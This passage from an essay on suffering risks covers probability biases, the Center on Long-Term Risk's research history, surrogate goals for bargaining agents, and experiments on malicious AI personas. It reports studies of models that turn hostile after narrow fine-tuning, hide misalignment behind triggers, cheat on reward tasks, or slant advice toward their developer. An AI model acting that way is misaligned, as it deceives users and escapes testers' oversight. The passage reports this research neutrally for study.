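P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

Tversky and Kahneman told 142 undergraduates about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They then asked which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent of the students chose it.

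To test whether students had taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, Tversky and Kahneman added the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Of another 75 people, 57 per cent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When 60 people were asked which option they would bet on to win ten dollars, 56 per cent chose the feminist bank teller. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent made the error. It almost disappeared when the researchers left out the description and called Linda only a 31-year-old woman, so people were evidently judging how well each option fitted the description.

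Examples that come easily to mind can have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a minute to list seven-letter words ending in "ing", or seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place. Every word of the first kind is also one of the second, yet students listed an average of 6.4 words ending in "ing" and 2.9 with "n" in sixth place. When people estimated how many of each kind they would find in four pages of a novel, their median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7.

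In 1982 the researchers also asked 245 students and 115 participants in a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Some people saw only an event, and others saw the same event together with a possible cause.

| Event | Added cause | Who answered | Estimate for event alone | Estimate for event and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
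| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | The Soviet Union invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30 per cent | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The estimates are geometric means. In each case the longer version must be less probable, but people rated it more probable. In another essay, *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky pointed out that each forecaster saw only one version of the diplomatic question, so nobody could have read the shorter one as "suspension but no invasion". He suggested that readers count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions.

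Another of the experiments is closer to torment fiction because it concerns motive. The researchers described a businessman, once convicted of smuggling and now under police investigation, and asked students to rank what the police might find. One group's list included the possibility that he had killed an employee, and 23 per cent ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. The other group's list said that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50 per cent ranked this as more likely than drug addiction. Ellison also gave AM a motive, and a reader who would never have expected a computer to torture people may find it easier to believe when the computer has a grudge.

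These studies used a sentence or two of text, so they don't show what an hour of television does. The effects on forecasts were also moderate. Adding a cause raised the estimates by a factor of 1.4 to 3.4, and an estimate of one in a thousand would still be low after such an increase.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set bounds on its probability, but they objected to scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities. Good storytelling also helped their own work. According to the *Blackwell Handbook of Judgment and Decision Making*, many of the problems they posed were persuasive because readers could easily imagine them.

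### The reply: missing examples and many routes

Daniel had used the same line of research to argue that people underestimate unprecedented events, including s-risks. This is a good reason to distrust an immediate feeling that s-risks are absurd, but it does not show what the right estimate is. It applies equally to unprecedented good outcomes, such as a galaxy full of blissful minds.

Althaus and Gloor made a more ambitious argument. They called the claim that powerful, indifferent AI might cause vast suffering a "disjunctive prediction", meaning that it comes true if any one of several things happens. Like Daniel's broad class of scenarios, it can be fairly likely even if none of those things is likely on its own. They added that people underestimate how likely such predictions are, and even judge them less likely than one of the events that would make them true. They cited Bar-Hillel and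 Neter's *How Alike Is It Versus How Likely Is It* (1993) for this.

In that study, participants read short descriptions of cases and ranked seven categories that each case might belong to. Some categories contained others, as "South American country" contains "Brazil". One group ranked the categories by probability and another by which they would bet on. For both groups, ranking "Brazil" above "South American country" is a mistake. The other two groups ranked the categories by which they would predict or by how suitable they seemed, and for them the same ranking is reasonable, since "Brazil" is a more informative prediction. All four groups ranked the narrower category above the broader one about equally often, which suggests that people were judging how well a category fit the case even when asked about probability.

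The study therefore supports only part of what Althaus and Gloor claimed. Its participants sorted cases into nested categories and did not have to add up separate ways a future event could happen. Carlson and Yates came closer to testing this in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*. In two studies, they found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, and that the pattern looks like averaging. Someone who averaged a 10 per cent chance and a 2 per cent chance would get 6 per cent, when the right answer cannot be below 10.

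The objection to stories and the reply to it are both about the same mistake in judging probability. In an earlier version of their paper, Bar-Hillel and Neter noted that the conjunction and disjunction fallacies are formally indistinguishable, since in both a person judges an event more probable than a broader event that includes it. A reader can therefore overestimate the chance of Joe Potter's punishment while underestimating the chance of large-scale digital suffering. Yudkowsky's objection is a reason to lower the first estimate, but not to dismiss Althaus and Gloor's argument for raising the second.

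### Ten routes and one story

Suppose there are ten independent routes to an s-risk, each with a 1 per cent chance. The chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent.

Now take a single story that needs five things to happen in turn, each with a 50 per cent chance given the ones before. Its chance is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3.1 per cent.

The story may well sound more convincing, since each step has a 50% chance of happening, but it is only a third as likely as the list.

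The result for the list depends heavily on whether the routes are independent. Most of the routes that FRI's writers described require software to be capable of suffering, and most reach a cosmic scale only if someone settles space. Suppose that all ten routes need the same condition, which has a 10 per cent chance of being met, and that each route then has a 10 per cent chance of happening. Each route still has a 1 per cent chance overall, but if one happens, the others become more likely.

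The estimate of 1 per cent may also be too high. If people reach it by imagining a vivid scenario for each route, they may inflate it about threefold, as the forecasters did with the chance of a diplomatic break.

| Assumptions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| Ten independent routes at 1% | 9.6% |
| Ten routes at 1%, with a common condition that has a 10% chance | 6.5% |
| Ten routes at 1%, with a common condition that has a 2% chance | 2.0% |
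| Ten independent routes at 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Ten routes at 0.3%, with a common condition that has a 10% chance | 2.6% |
| One story with five steps at 50% | 3.1% |

Either problem can remove the list's whole advantage. Splitting the list too finely is another mistake. Someone who divides each route in two and gives every half 1 per cent will end up with a total of 18 per cent without having learned anything new.

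The errors need not all be in the same direction. Althaus and Gloor quoted the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Reid Hastie, who thought people underestimate events they find hard to imagine. Suffering subroutines are hard to imagine, and no famous story features them. A reader who knows the fiction may therefore overestimate the risk from cruelty and underestimate the risk from accidents, so dividing every estimate by three would be the wrong correction.

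### Pascal's wager

An argument that combines a small probability with an enormous harm resembles Pascal's wager. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal considered the argument that people should obey religious commands however unlikely it is that God exists, because hell is too terrible to risk. In the written version of his talk, Daniel denied that the case for s-risks has this form.

People object to Pascal's wager for at least two reasons. A large enough stake makes up for any probability, however tiny, so the argument would justify almost anything. And there are many possible hells, with conflicting rules for avoiding them. Daniel concentrated on the second problem, writing that Pascal relied on "one arbitrarily selected ancient collection of books", which gives no reason to think one kind of hell more probable than its rivals. Worries about s-risks come from scientific theories and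 general knowledge of the world, which people can use to assign probabilities to many possible futures. The uncertainty will be large, but Daniel thought such reasoning "could in principle" show that the risk is not negligible.

This describes what a good argument would look like, but only "in principle", because Daniel did not work out such a distribution. He argued that the probability is not tiny by comparing s-risks with extinction caused by AI. Even Christiano's much lower guess on LessWrong, that s-risks are about 100 times less probable than x-risks, does not give a Pascalian probability. If x-risks had a 10 per cent chance, s-risks would have a chance of one in a thousand, and insurers routinely deal with risks of that size.

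The technologies that could create vast suffering could also create vast happiness. Althaus and Gloor argued that unknown factors should move any forecast towards an even balance between the two, and used this against optimists who expected a million times more happiness than suffering. But if the unknown possibilities are balanced, they cancel out for anyone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight. Such a person needs a specific reason to expect more suffering than happiness, such as the record of factory farming.

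Daniel's reply also applies to fiction. A person who feared s-risks because of *Black Mirror* would be making the mistake he attributed to Pascal, but relying on a television script instead of scripture. Brooker could just as easily have written a copy who enjoyed making toast, so the episode isn't evidence of how likely such suffering is.

### Risk factors

Later writers at the organisation tried ways of thinking about bad futures that did not begin with a terrible ending. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019), Tobias Baumann considered individual scenarios too speculative and looked instead for conditions that would make s-risks more likely or more severe. Disaster planners do something similar when they consider bad governance, which doesn't cause any particular natural disaster but makes the damage worse when one occurs.

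Baumann listed four factors. The simplest is technology powerful enough to create suffering on an astronomical scale, especially through space settlement. Another is a lack of effort to prevent s-risks, whether because people have not foreseen them, because competition keeps people from taking precautions, or because those in power don't care. The other two are weak protection against people who want to cause harm, and values that differ too much for compromise.

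He guessed that a world with all four failings would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because a society that works well in other ways can partly make up for a single failing. For instance, if politics produces fair compromises, even a few people who care about suffering might secure measures against it that take few resources.

The approach leads to some conclusions that a story would not easily suggest. Baumann thought that strong defences might be a greater danger for s-risks than the attacker-favouring weapons strategists usually worry about, because nobody could then stop a ruler from doing terrible things at home. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* has a version of this problem, in civilisations that run their own hells, but a reader would be more likely to remember the hells than the balance of military power.

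A factor such as "weak law enforcement" contains far fewer assumptions than a plot, so the conjunction rule lowers its probability much less. People can also observe some of the factors today, unlike Potter's simulation. But the factors do not provide a probability, and one has to imagine at least a rough scenario to see why a factor matters. They can also conflict with particular cases. Baumann wanted better policing of people who cause harm, but in "White Christmas" the police leave Potter's copy running. That society enforces its laws well but has no concern for digital minds, so stronger police would not help the copy.

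### Stories written forwards

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at CLR, kept the detailed story but wrote it differently. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) describes the development of AI year by year. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued in the same way. He explained that "most stories are written backwards" because the author has an ending in mind and arranges events to reach it.

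A writer who has already chosen the ending, such as a computer torturing the last five humans, will look for events that lead there and can usually find some that sound plausible. Someone writing forwards has to ask what would most probably happen next, even if that spoils the plot. Kokotajlo found that this made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". He sometimes kept a development he thought implausible because he could not think of a better one.

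A forward story is still a conjunction of predictions, so the whole is almost certain to be wrong, and Kokotajlo expected reality to diverge from his quickly. But the separate predictions can still be useful. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 completely right, 9 ambiguous or partly right and 7 wrong. The share that was completely right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The reader graded them in about an hour, mostly by intuition, so the exact numbers matter less than the fact that someone could grade the story, which nobody can do with Ellison's.

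Kokotajlo's method also treats digital minds differently from *Black Mirror*. In his version of 2026, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, which learn to describe their feelings in whatever way their training rewards. Some talk about what is painful for them, but nobody can establish whether they feel anything. In "White Christmas", Brooker makes it clear to viewers that the digital minds do feel.

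One forward story cannot show how likely an outcome is. Kokotajlo wrote that CLR wanted a collection of them to use in discussions of strategy, but even a large collection would mainly record what its writers expected. Writers who work together would probably share many assumptions, much as the ten routes share a condition.

The method also became difficult at the point where s-risks would begin to matter. Kokotajlo later explained that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027, and that he stopped because he found writing about a takeover "difficult and confusing". In 2025 he and several co-authors returned to the problem with a longer scenario, *AI 2027*, which drew on trends, war games and comments from experts, according to Manuel's EA Forum post of the same name. Their review of its first year, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that the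 quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

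## What the researchers worked on

Before 2020, FRI's researchers wrote very little about sadists, revenge or hateful machines. Fiction can affect which subjects researchers choose without appearing in their arguments, but if torment fiction had done this at FRI, its researchers would probably have written a good deal about these subjects after 2016. Their work on deliberate harm was mainly about threats, which people and AIs can make without wanting anyone to suffer. Malice became a major subject only in 2025, when the organisation, by then called CLR, concentrated on experiments with language models.

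### Fifty-seven outputs

The Center on Long-Term Risk's catalogue of its research has 140 entries, dated 2009 to 2026, and 57 of them are from 2016 to 2020. Most entries are labelled by subject area. The table below counts each entry once, whether it is a blog post or a journal article, under the year given in the catalogue. It omits the label "Safe Pareto Improvements", the name of a current research agenda, because the three entries with that label also have another.

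| Area | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritisation and macrostrategy | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Ethics and meta-ethics | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| AI forecasting | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Multi-agent systems | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Decision theory | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| No label | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| All | 9 | 21 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 57 |

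CLR labels eight entries "Multi-agent systems", its term for work on conflict and cooperation between AIs. The 2020 research agenda on conflict, which CLR files under prioritisation, would make nine. This count probably understates the interest in conflict, since one of the decision theory entries is about blackmail. Much of the other work on decision theory is about when an agent should cooperate with others who reason as it does.

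Six entries have no label. Two are about cooperating with agents in distant parts of the universe and would fit under decision theory. Two are about the pace of AI development, one is about the limits of treating people as goal-directed agents, and one is Daniel's Boston talk.

No label refers to cruelty. Judging by the summaries, cruelty is the main subject of only one of the 57 entries, a 2020 essay on malevolent people in power. Sotala and Gloor's 2017 paper, which has a page on technologies that enable cruelty, is filed under prioritisation. The ethics entries are mostly about what makes suffering bad and how much it counts. In one, the writer imagines training software to recognise suffering from labelled pictures, and suggests using documentary images of war atrocities and factory farms.

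These figures are a rough guide. CLR's current staff maintain the labels, which may not match how FRI's researchers saw their work at the time, and a short note counts as much as a long agenda. The catalogue also omits unpublished work, which is how the most influential idea about conflict began.

### Threatening something harmless

A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal that someone gives an agent so that threats target that goal instead of what the agent's owner cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, while working at FRI. Baumann coined the name and published the first account, on his own website in December 2017 and on FRI's blog in February 2018. He credited Oesterheld with bringing up the idea in conversation.

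Oesterheld therefore had the idea at least five months before Daniel told the Boston audience about Greta. The 2014 *Black Mirror* episode itself is harder to rule out as the inspiration, because nobody outside the organisation can check what prompted unpublished work. But the published accounts explain the idea using examples about money and lumps of metal, and none of them mentions a story.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for his business. Alice tells the agent that she will spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking Bob unless he leaves the local market. Bob can prepare by making his agent care about Alice burning 100 dollars exactly as much as it cares about her spending the money on advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the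 money instead. This threat costs her the same and is just as likely to work, but Bob loses nothing if the agent refuses and she carries it out.

To see who gains, suppose the market is worth 400 dollars to Bob and 300 to Alice, the advertisements would do 1,000 dollars of damage, and the agent gives in to 80 per cent of such threats.

| | Alice threatens to advertise | Alice threatens to burn money |
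|---|---|---|
| Bob's loss if the agent gives in | $400 | $400 |
| Bob's loss if the agent refuses | $1,000 | $0 |
| Bob's expected loss | $520 | $320 |
| Alice's expected gain | $220 | $220 |

Bob's bargaining power is unchanged because his agent gives in as often as before and gives up the same thing. He still loses the market most of the time. The surrogate goal removes only the harm that follows when bargaining fails.

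It also leaves Alice no worse off, which is an advantage over simply refusing to negotiate. If Bob told his agent never to give in, Alice's threats would become worthless. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann worried that extortionists might punish people for such policies to discourage others, and that the punishment would hit something those people really cared about. He wanted surrogate goals to make threats neither more nor less attractive.

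In the LessWrong discussion of Daniel's talk, Christiano thought almost all s-risks came from threats against civilisations that hate suffering. An extortionist might threaten such a civilisation with simulating a billion people in agony. Baumann's example of a harmless target for such threats was a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres in diameter. If the civilisation's AI cared as much about preventing this sphere as about preventing the agony, the extortionist could threaten to make the sphere instead. If the AI then refused the demand, the extortionist would make the sphere, and nobody would suffer.

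Surrogate goals would be useless against AM, the computer in Ellison's story. AM wants its prisoners to suffer and asks for nothing in return, so it has no reason to accept a substitute. Matt, who breaks Greta's copy to make her work, is more like the extortionist because he wants obedience. But a surrogate goal might not help the copy either, because she has feelings, and a dread of platinum spheres strong enough to make her obey would probably be another form of suffering. Surrogate goals are best suited to agents that can act to prevent something without feeling anything about it.

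In a footnote, Baumann suggested people's strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books as a human parallel. Burning a flag does the country no material harm, yet people who want to provoke its citizens may do that instead of something worse. He admitted that the comparison was debatable and that presumably nobody had planned these reactions.

### How a surrogate goal can fail

A badly chosen surrogate goal could distract an agent from its real work. Baumann picked a sphere of an exact size because such objects almost never occur naturally, so the agent can normally ignore them. Another option is a dormant goal that takes effect only in response to a threat. The agent must then reliably recognise threats and distinguish them from ordinary offers to trade, which Baumann thought quite difficult.

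The extortionist might also threaten both goals at once. If the surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would threaten both that goal and the target's own survival. Even if the surrogate goal were unrelated, an extortionist who wanted a bigger threat could threaten the original goal as well. Baumann suggested making the harm grow with the size of the sphere, so that an extortionist who wanted a bigger threat could threaten to make a larger sphere.

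Private information causes a different problem, which Baumann raised in a second post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. Suppose Alice's advertising campaign would cost her only 60 dollars, but Bob does not know this. Burning 100 dollars would then cost her more than advertising, so she goes back to threatening him with advertisements. Bob could guard against this by making his agent just as worried about Alice burning 50 dollars. But if her advertising really costs 100 dollars, this raises her expected gain from extortion from 220 to 230 dollars, so Bob has to weigh the better protection against a worse bargaining position.

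The extortionist must also believe that the agent cares about the surrogate goal. People usually judge what others care about by what they do. An agent's frequent efforts to avoid death are good evidence that it wants to live, but if it never spends anything on preventing platinum spheres, others have no evidence that it minds them. Spending money on prevention would be convincing but wasteful. Baumann hoped that developers could avoid this trade-off by building AI systems whose goals anyone could inspect.

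Extortion of groups is harder still. A death threat against one person affects the whole family. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat against any one goal affects only one relative, so the extortionist may still prefer the death threat. The relatives would need to coordinate their surrogate goals so that the new threats affected the same people as the old ones.

Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea in his note on outcomes worse than extinction. He rejected it because an agent that came to care about platinum spheres would have a reason to remove that goal or to protect it from threats too, perhaps by adopting another surrogate goal. Baumann replied that the agent could commit itself to keeping the new goal, though he was unsure how to build such a commitment.

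### From the 2020 agenda to safe Pareto improvements

Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, focuses on conflict between AIs. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary, it sets out promising technical and political ways to avoid such conflict, drawing on international relations, game theory, behavioural economics, machine learning, decision theory and formal epistemology. This list does not include fiction. One section of the agenda discusses surrogate goals.

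Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, then gave the idea a mathematical treatment under a broader name, safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. What makes it "safe" is that the parties do not have to know in advance how they would otherwise have bargained. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which CLR published in April 2026, gave a general definition. Let p be the strategies the parties would have used, f(p) the changed strategies and uᵢ the payoff to party i. The change f is a safe Pareto improvement if

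uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p)

for every party and for every p in the range of strategies under consideration.

DiGiovanni worried about AIs that can bind themselves, or their successors, to a course of action. Two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource before learning that the other had done the same. The demands would add up to 120 per cent, and neither successor could back down.

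In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs, A and B, negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. A demands half the influence, while B demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Under a safe Pareto improvement, each makes the same demand as before, but they agree that if the talks fail, they will fight for control without doomsday devices. Neither has conceded anything, they don't have to agree on what is fair, and the outcome is better for both.

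Such an agreement can still fail, because the parties might bargain harder once they know that failing to reach a deal will be less terrible. B might now demand 90 per cent, much as an insured driver might take more risks. DiGiovanni proposes that each side participate only if the other's demands are the same as they would have been without the agreement. The parties might also disagree about which safer form of conflict to use, which would create a new bargaining problem.

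A well-meant safety rule could also prevent an agreement. Developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni thought that AIs powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but that early mistakes like this one could remove the option.

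One of DiGiovanni's main examples closely resembles the plot of Banks's torment novel *Surface Detail*. In the example, the parties bargain as usual, and if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The novel's civilisations use a simulated war to settle the future of their digital hells, but the opponents of the hells start losing and break the agreement. The risk of such a breach is one reason DiGiovanni's proposals depend on credible commitments.

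But the agenda does not cite Banks. Its precedents are single combat and "counting coup", a practice among Native American peoples of the Great Plains in which warriors could win honour by touching an enemy without killing him. Both are much older than the novel, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the novel influenced the researchers. Even if it did, they took the war from it, and the hells play no part in the proposal.

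### Testing surrogate goals on language models

Surrogate goals were entirely theoretical until April 2026, when Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt one. GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios, which the researchers corrected. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. If he refuses, it will spread damaging rumours about him or, in the alternative version, burn the same amount of its own money. The models had to decide whether to give in, and the researchers sampled 20 answers to each threat.

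Ideally, a model with the surrogate goal would give in to money-burning threats exactly as often as it had originally given in to ordinary ones. The researchers tried several ways to achieve this. The simplest was a written instruction. Another was fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small set of examples. A third used three separate requests, in which the model checked for a money-burning threat, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original.

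Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method came a close second, and the instruction alone did much worse. The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat. A model should behave normally in these, and the three-step method changed the chance of intervening by only about 1 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points, and the written instruction alone changed it by more than 10 in some models.

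In the preliminary tests, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the experiment trivial. Others gave in just as often to real threats as to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend money baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers had to rewrite the instructions before they could test surrogate goals.

The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were old by the time the paper appeared, and newer ones may understand threats better. The experiment tested only the target of the threat. It did not show that an extortionist would believe in the surrogate goal and threaten it instead. Baumann had pointed out that the method fails without that belief.

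### Malevolent people

Work on cruelty started later and looked first at human beings. Baumann's 2019 list of risk factors included weak protection against people who want to cause harm. He and Althaus developed the point in 2020 in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They started with real dictators who showed strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits and were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. They suggested, among other measures, developing tests for these traits that people cannot cheat, to screen candidates for powerful positions.

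There is better historical evidence about cruel rulers than about digital torture, because cruel people have repeatedly won control of states and researchers can study how they did it. Researchers don't know what such a person would do with technology that doesn't exist yet, and Sotala and Gloor filled that gap with stories in 2017.

A later EA Forum post, *Choosing a research topic is a whole research project in itself*, divides an actor's dangerousness into dangerous preferences, willingness to act on them, and resources. AM has all three. Most cruel people lack the resources, which is why Althaus and Baumann focused on those who might gain power.

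### How training could produce spite

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), CLR researchers Nicolas Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton turned to spite in AI systems, meaning a desire for others to do badly even if one ends up worse off oneself. They wanted to know which failures of AI design would have the worst results, and whether developers who failed to make AI do what people intend could still prevent those. CLR files the work under multi-agent systems, along with its work on bargaining.

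A simple bargaining game shows why the subjects belong together. One player proposes how to divide 100 units, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the second player values its own share minus s times the proposer's share, where s measures its spite. It will accept an offer of x units only if

x − s(100 − x) ≥ 0, or x ≥ 100s / (1 + s).

Without spite, s is zero and the player accepts even 1 unit, since that is better than nothing. If s is one half, the player refuses anything below 33⅓ units. A proposer who knows this has to offer about a third of the total, so the spiteful player does much better. Training that rewards an AI only for the units it wins could therefore make it spiteful, even without rewarding it for harming anyone.

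The spiteful disposition might persist after training. An agent with the same level of spite would give up 1 unit of its own payoff whenever doing so reduced someone else's by more than 2. Its threat to refuse increases its payoff in the game, but the same preference could lead it to harm people who are not bargaining with it and have nothing it wants. In the guide to s-risks, DiGiovanni suggested that vengeful AI could similarly arise from selection pressures like those that produced vengefulness in humans.

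The game shows only that training could favour spite under certain conditions. If proposers cannot tell which players are spiteful, they have no reason to offer those players more, and spiteful players lose money by refusing offers. Experiments would have to establish how often real training meets the conditions.

AM's hatred comes from a grievance against its makers. An AI could become spiteful through training without any grievance, and its spite could be directed at anyone it dealt with, including other AIs. It would still value others' losses for their own sake, and its victims might not notice much difference from AM. The difference matters more to developers, who could look for spite during training and change the games or rewards that produce it.

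Spite also differs from carrying out a threat. Alice burns her 100 dollars to show that she keeps her word, though she would rather have kept the money. A surrogate goal might satisfy her, but it would not satisfy an agent that wanted Bob to suffer.

### From conflict to malicious personas

By 2024, CLR's main concern was the deliberate creation of suffering in conflicts between advanced AI systems, according to Mia Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*. This is close to the conflict route, one of three that Daniel had described in Boston, along with accidents and evil intent.

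Niels Warncke's *Model Persona Research Agenda* for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) replaced it in 2026. Warncke wrote that CLR now also considered motives for creating suffering "outside of conflict". CLR had also moved from measuring dangerous traits to understanding how they arise and how to steer them. In this work, a persona is a set of traits that tend to occur together in a model's behaviour. CLR is interested in malicious traits, "like spitefulness, sadism, and punitiveness".

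That list would fit AM very well, and CLR's output has changed a lot. Of the 23 entries for 2025 and 2026 in its catalogue, 14 are labelled "Model Personas" and seven concern safe Pareto improvements. The persona label is broad, though. One of the 14 is a study of whether models' own preferences bias their advice. In it, Claude Opus 4.8 rated the AI bubble less likely to burst when a user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the company was OpenAI.

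In its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gave practical reasons for the change. It would put most of its research effort into language-model experiments that outsiders could readily understand, because it wanted to build a reputation and closer relationships with AI companies and government safety institutes. It expected many of the technical measures against s-risks to go through these organizations.

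In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) argued that personas offer a tractable way to influence how a model behaves in situations its training did not cover. They thought preventing malicious personas would probably reduce both x-risks and s-risks. Their opening example is a commercial product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which became notorious in early 2023 for hostile and threatening messages.

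### Emergent misalignment

The best-known experiment in this line of work is on what the researchers called emergent misalignment. It first appeared as a preprint in 2025, and *Nature* published a later version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). Warncke worked at CLR, and most of the other authors worked elsewhere.

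The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws without warning the user. The examples contained nothing about enslaving or physically harming people. When the researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, some of its answers contained the claim that AI should enslave humanity, and others contained harmful or violent advice.

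According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, which the original model rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original gave none. The effect also appeared in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and the highest rate the researchers observed was about 50 per cent.

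Control experiments helped narrow down the cause. According to the follow-up study *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and it mattered whether the assistant seemed to be deceiving someone. The researchers also trained models to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger. These models gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know it could miss the problem.

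The model may have learned to behave like an assistant that would secretly give people dangerous code. This would explain the control results, but the researchers did not claim to have a full explanation. According to Nature Asia's English summary, it is also unclear how the bad behaviour spreads from one task to another.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers about enslaving humanity sound like AM, but its hostility was much less consistent. It still gave acceptable answers to most of the test questions, while AM never loses interest in torturing its prisoners. The experiment shows that a small amount of training can make a model express hostility in many contexts, but not that the model has a lasting wish to hurt anyone or would plan to do so.

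Language models learn from text that includes fiction and discussions of it, so a fine-tuned model might well name AM if someone asked which fictional computer it admired. That answer would show that the model had learned about Ellison's story and associated it with the role it was playing, but not that the researchers got their question from the story. Their question came from a surprising result in training, although Betley and colleagues' paper appeared for a time on CLR's website under a research agenda called "Preventing Malevolent AI", a title that could easily suggest otherwise.

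Later experiments produced similar effects from even milder material. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on more than a thousand examples of cheating at harmless tasks, such as writing a poem to exploit a flaw in the marking scheme. One of the models, GPT-4.1, then produced fantasies about dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. Anders Cairns Woodruff trained the same model on unpopular tastes in subjects such as music and architecture, after which an average of 15.9 per cent of its answers to the original test questions were misaligned. Hateful machines in fiction usually have a reason for their hatred, but these training sets contained nothing resembling one.

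CLR's researchers have also looked for remedies. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Daniel Tan and colleagues added an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then removed it after training. In one test, they trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the model kept the capitals but answered in English. Apparently, the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training did less to change the model's general habits.

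The same method reduced emergent misalignment, but in 2026 Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues reported that prompts similar to the training instruction could still bring out the unwanted trait. They reduced this effect by leaving the instruction out of examples they were confident were safe and training on those examples with a variety of ordinary prompts.

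## The case that the stories distorted the field, and the replies

Stories could give the public a false picture of what s-risk researchers worry about, or they could change what the researchers work on. A forum user can wrongly believe the subject is vengeful machines without affecting the research. The catalogue of FRI's and CLR's work contains so little about cruelty before 2020 that it is easier to argue that the stories misled the public than that they changed the research.

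The complaints about the stories also need separate answers, because they are not entirely consistent with each other. For instance, someone who dismisses s-risks as science fiction is probably not anxious about them.

### Cruelty, indifference and conflict

One complaint is that the stories drew attention to cruelty and away from indifference and conflict. Some public introductions do mention cruelty early. Effective Thesis' *Preventing S-risks*, a page for students looking for a research topic, starts its examples with leaders "high in sadism or psychopathy" who could use new technology to stay in power. Benjamin Hilton's *'S-risks'* (2022), a page for the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, begins with a permanent totalitarian dictatorship and lists deliberate harm before accidents and natural suffering.

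But there have been many real dictators, and neither page uses a story to introduce them. Hilton also defined deliberate harm broadly enough to include conflicts in which everyone loses, and noted that s-risk work on AI often concerns how AI systems interact with each other.

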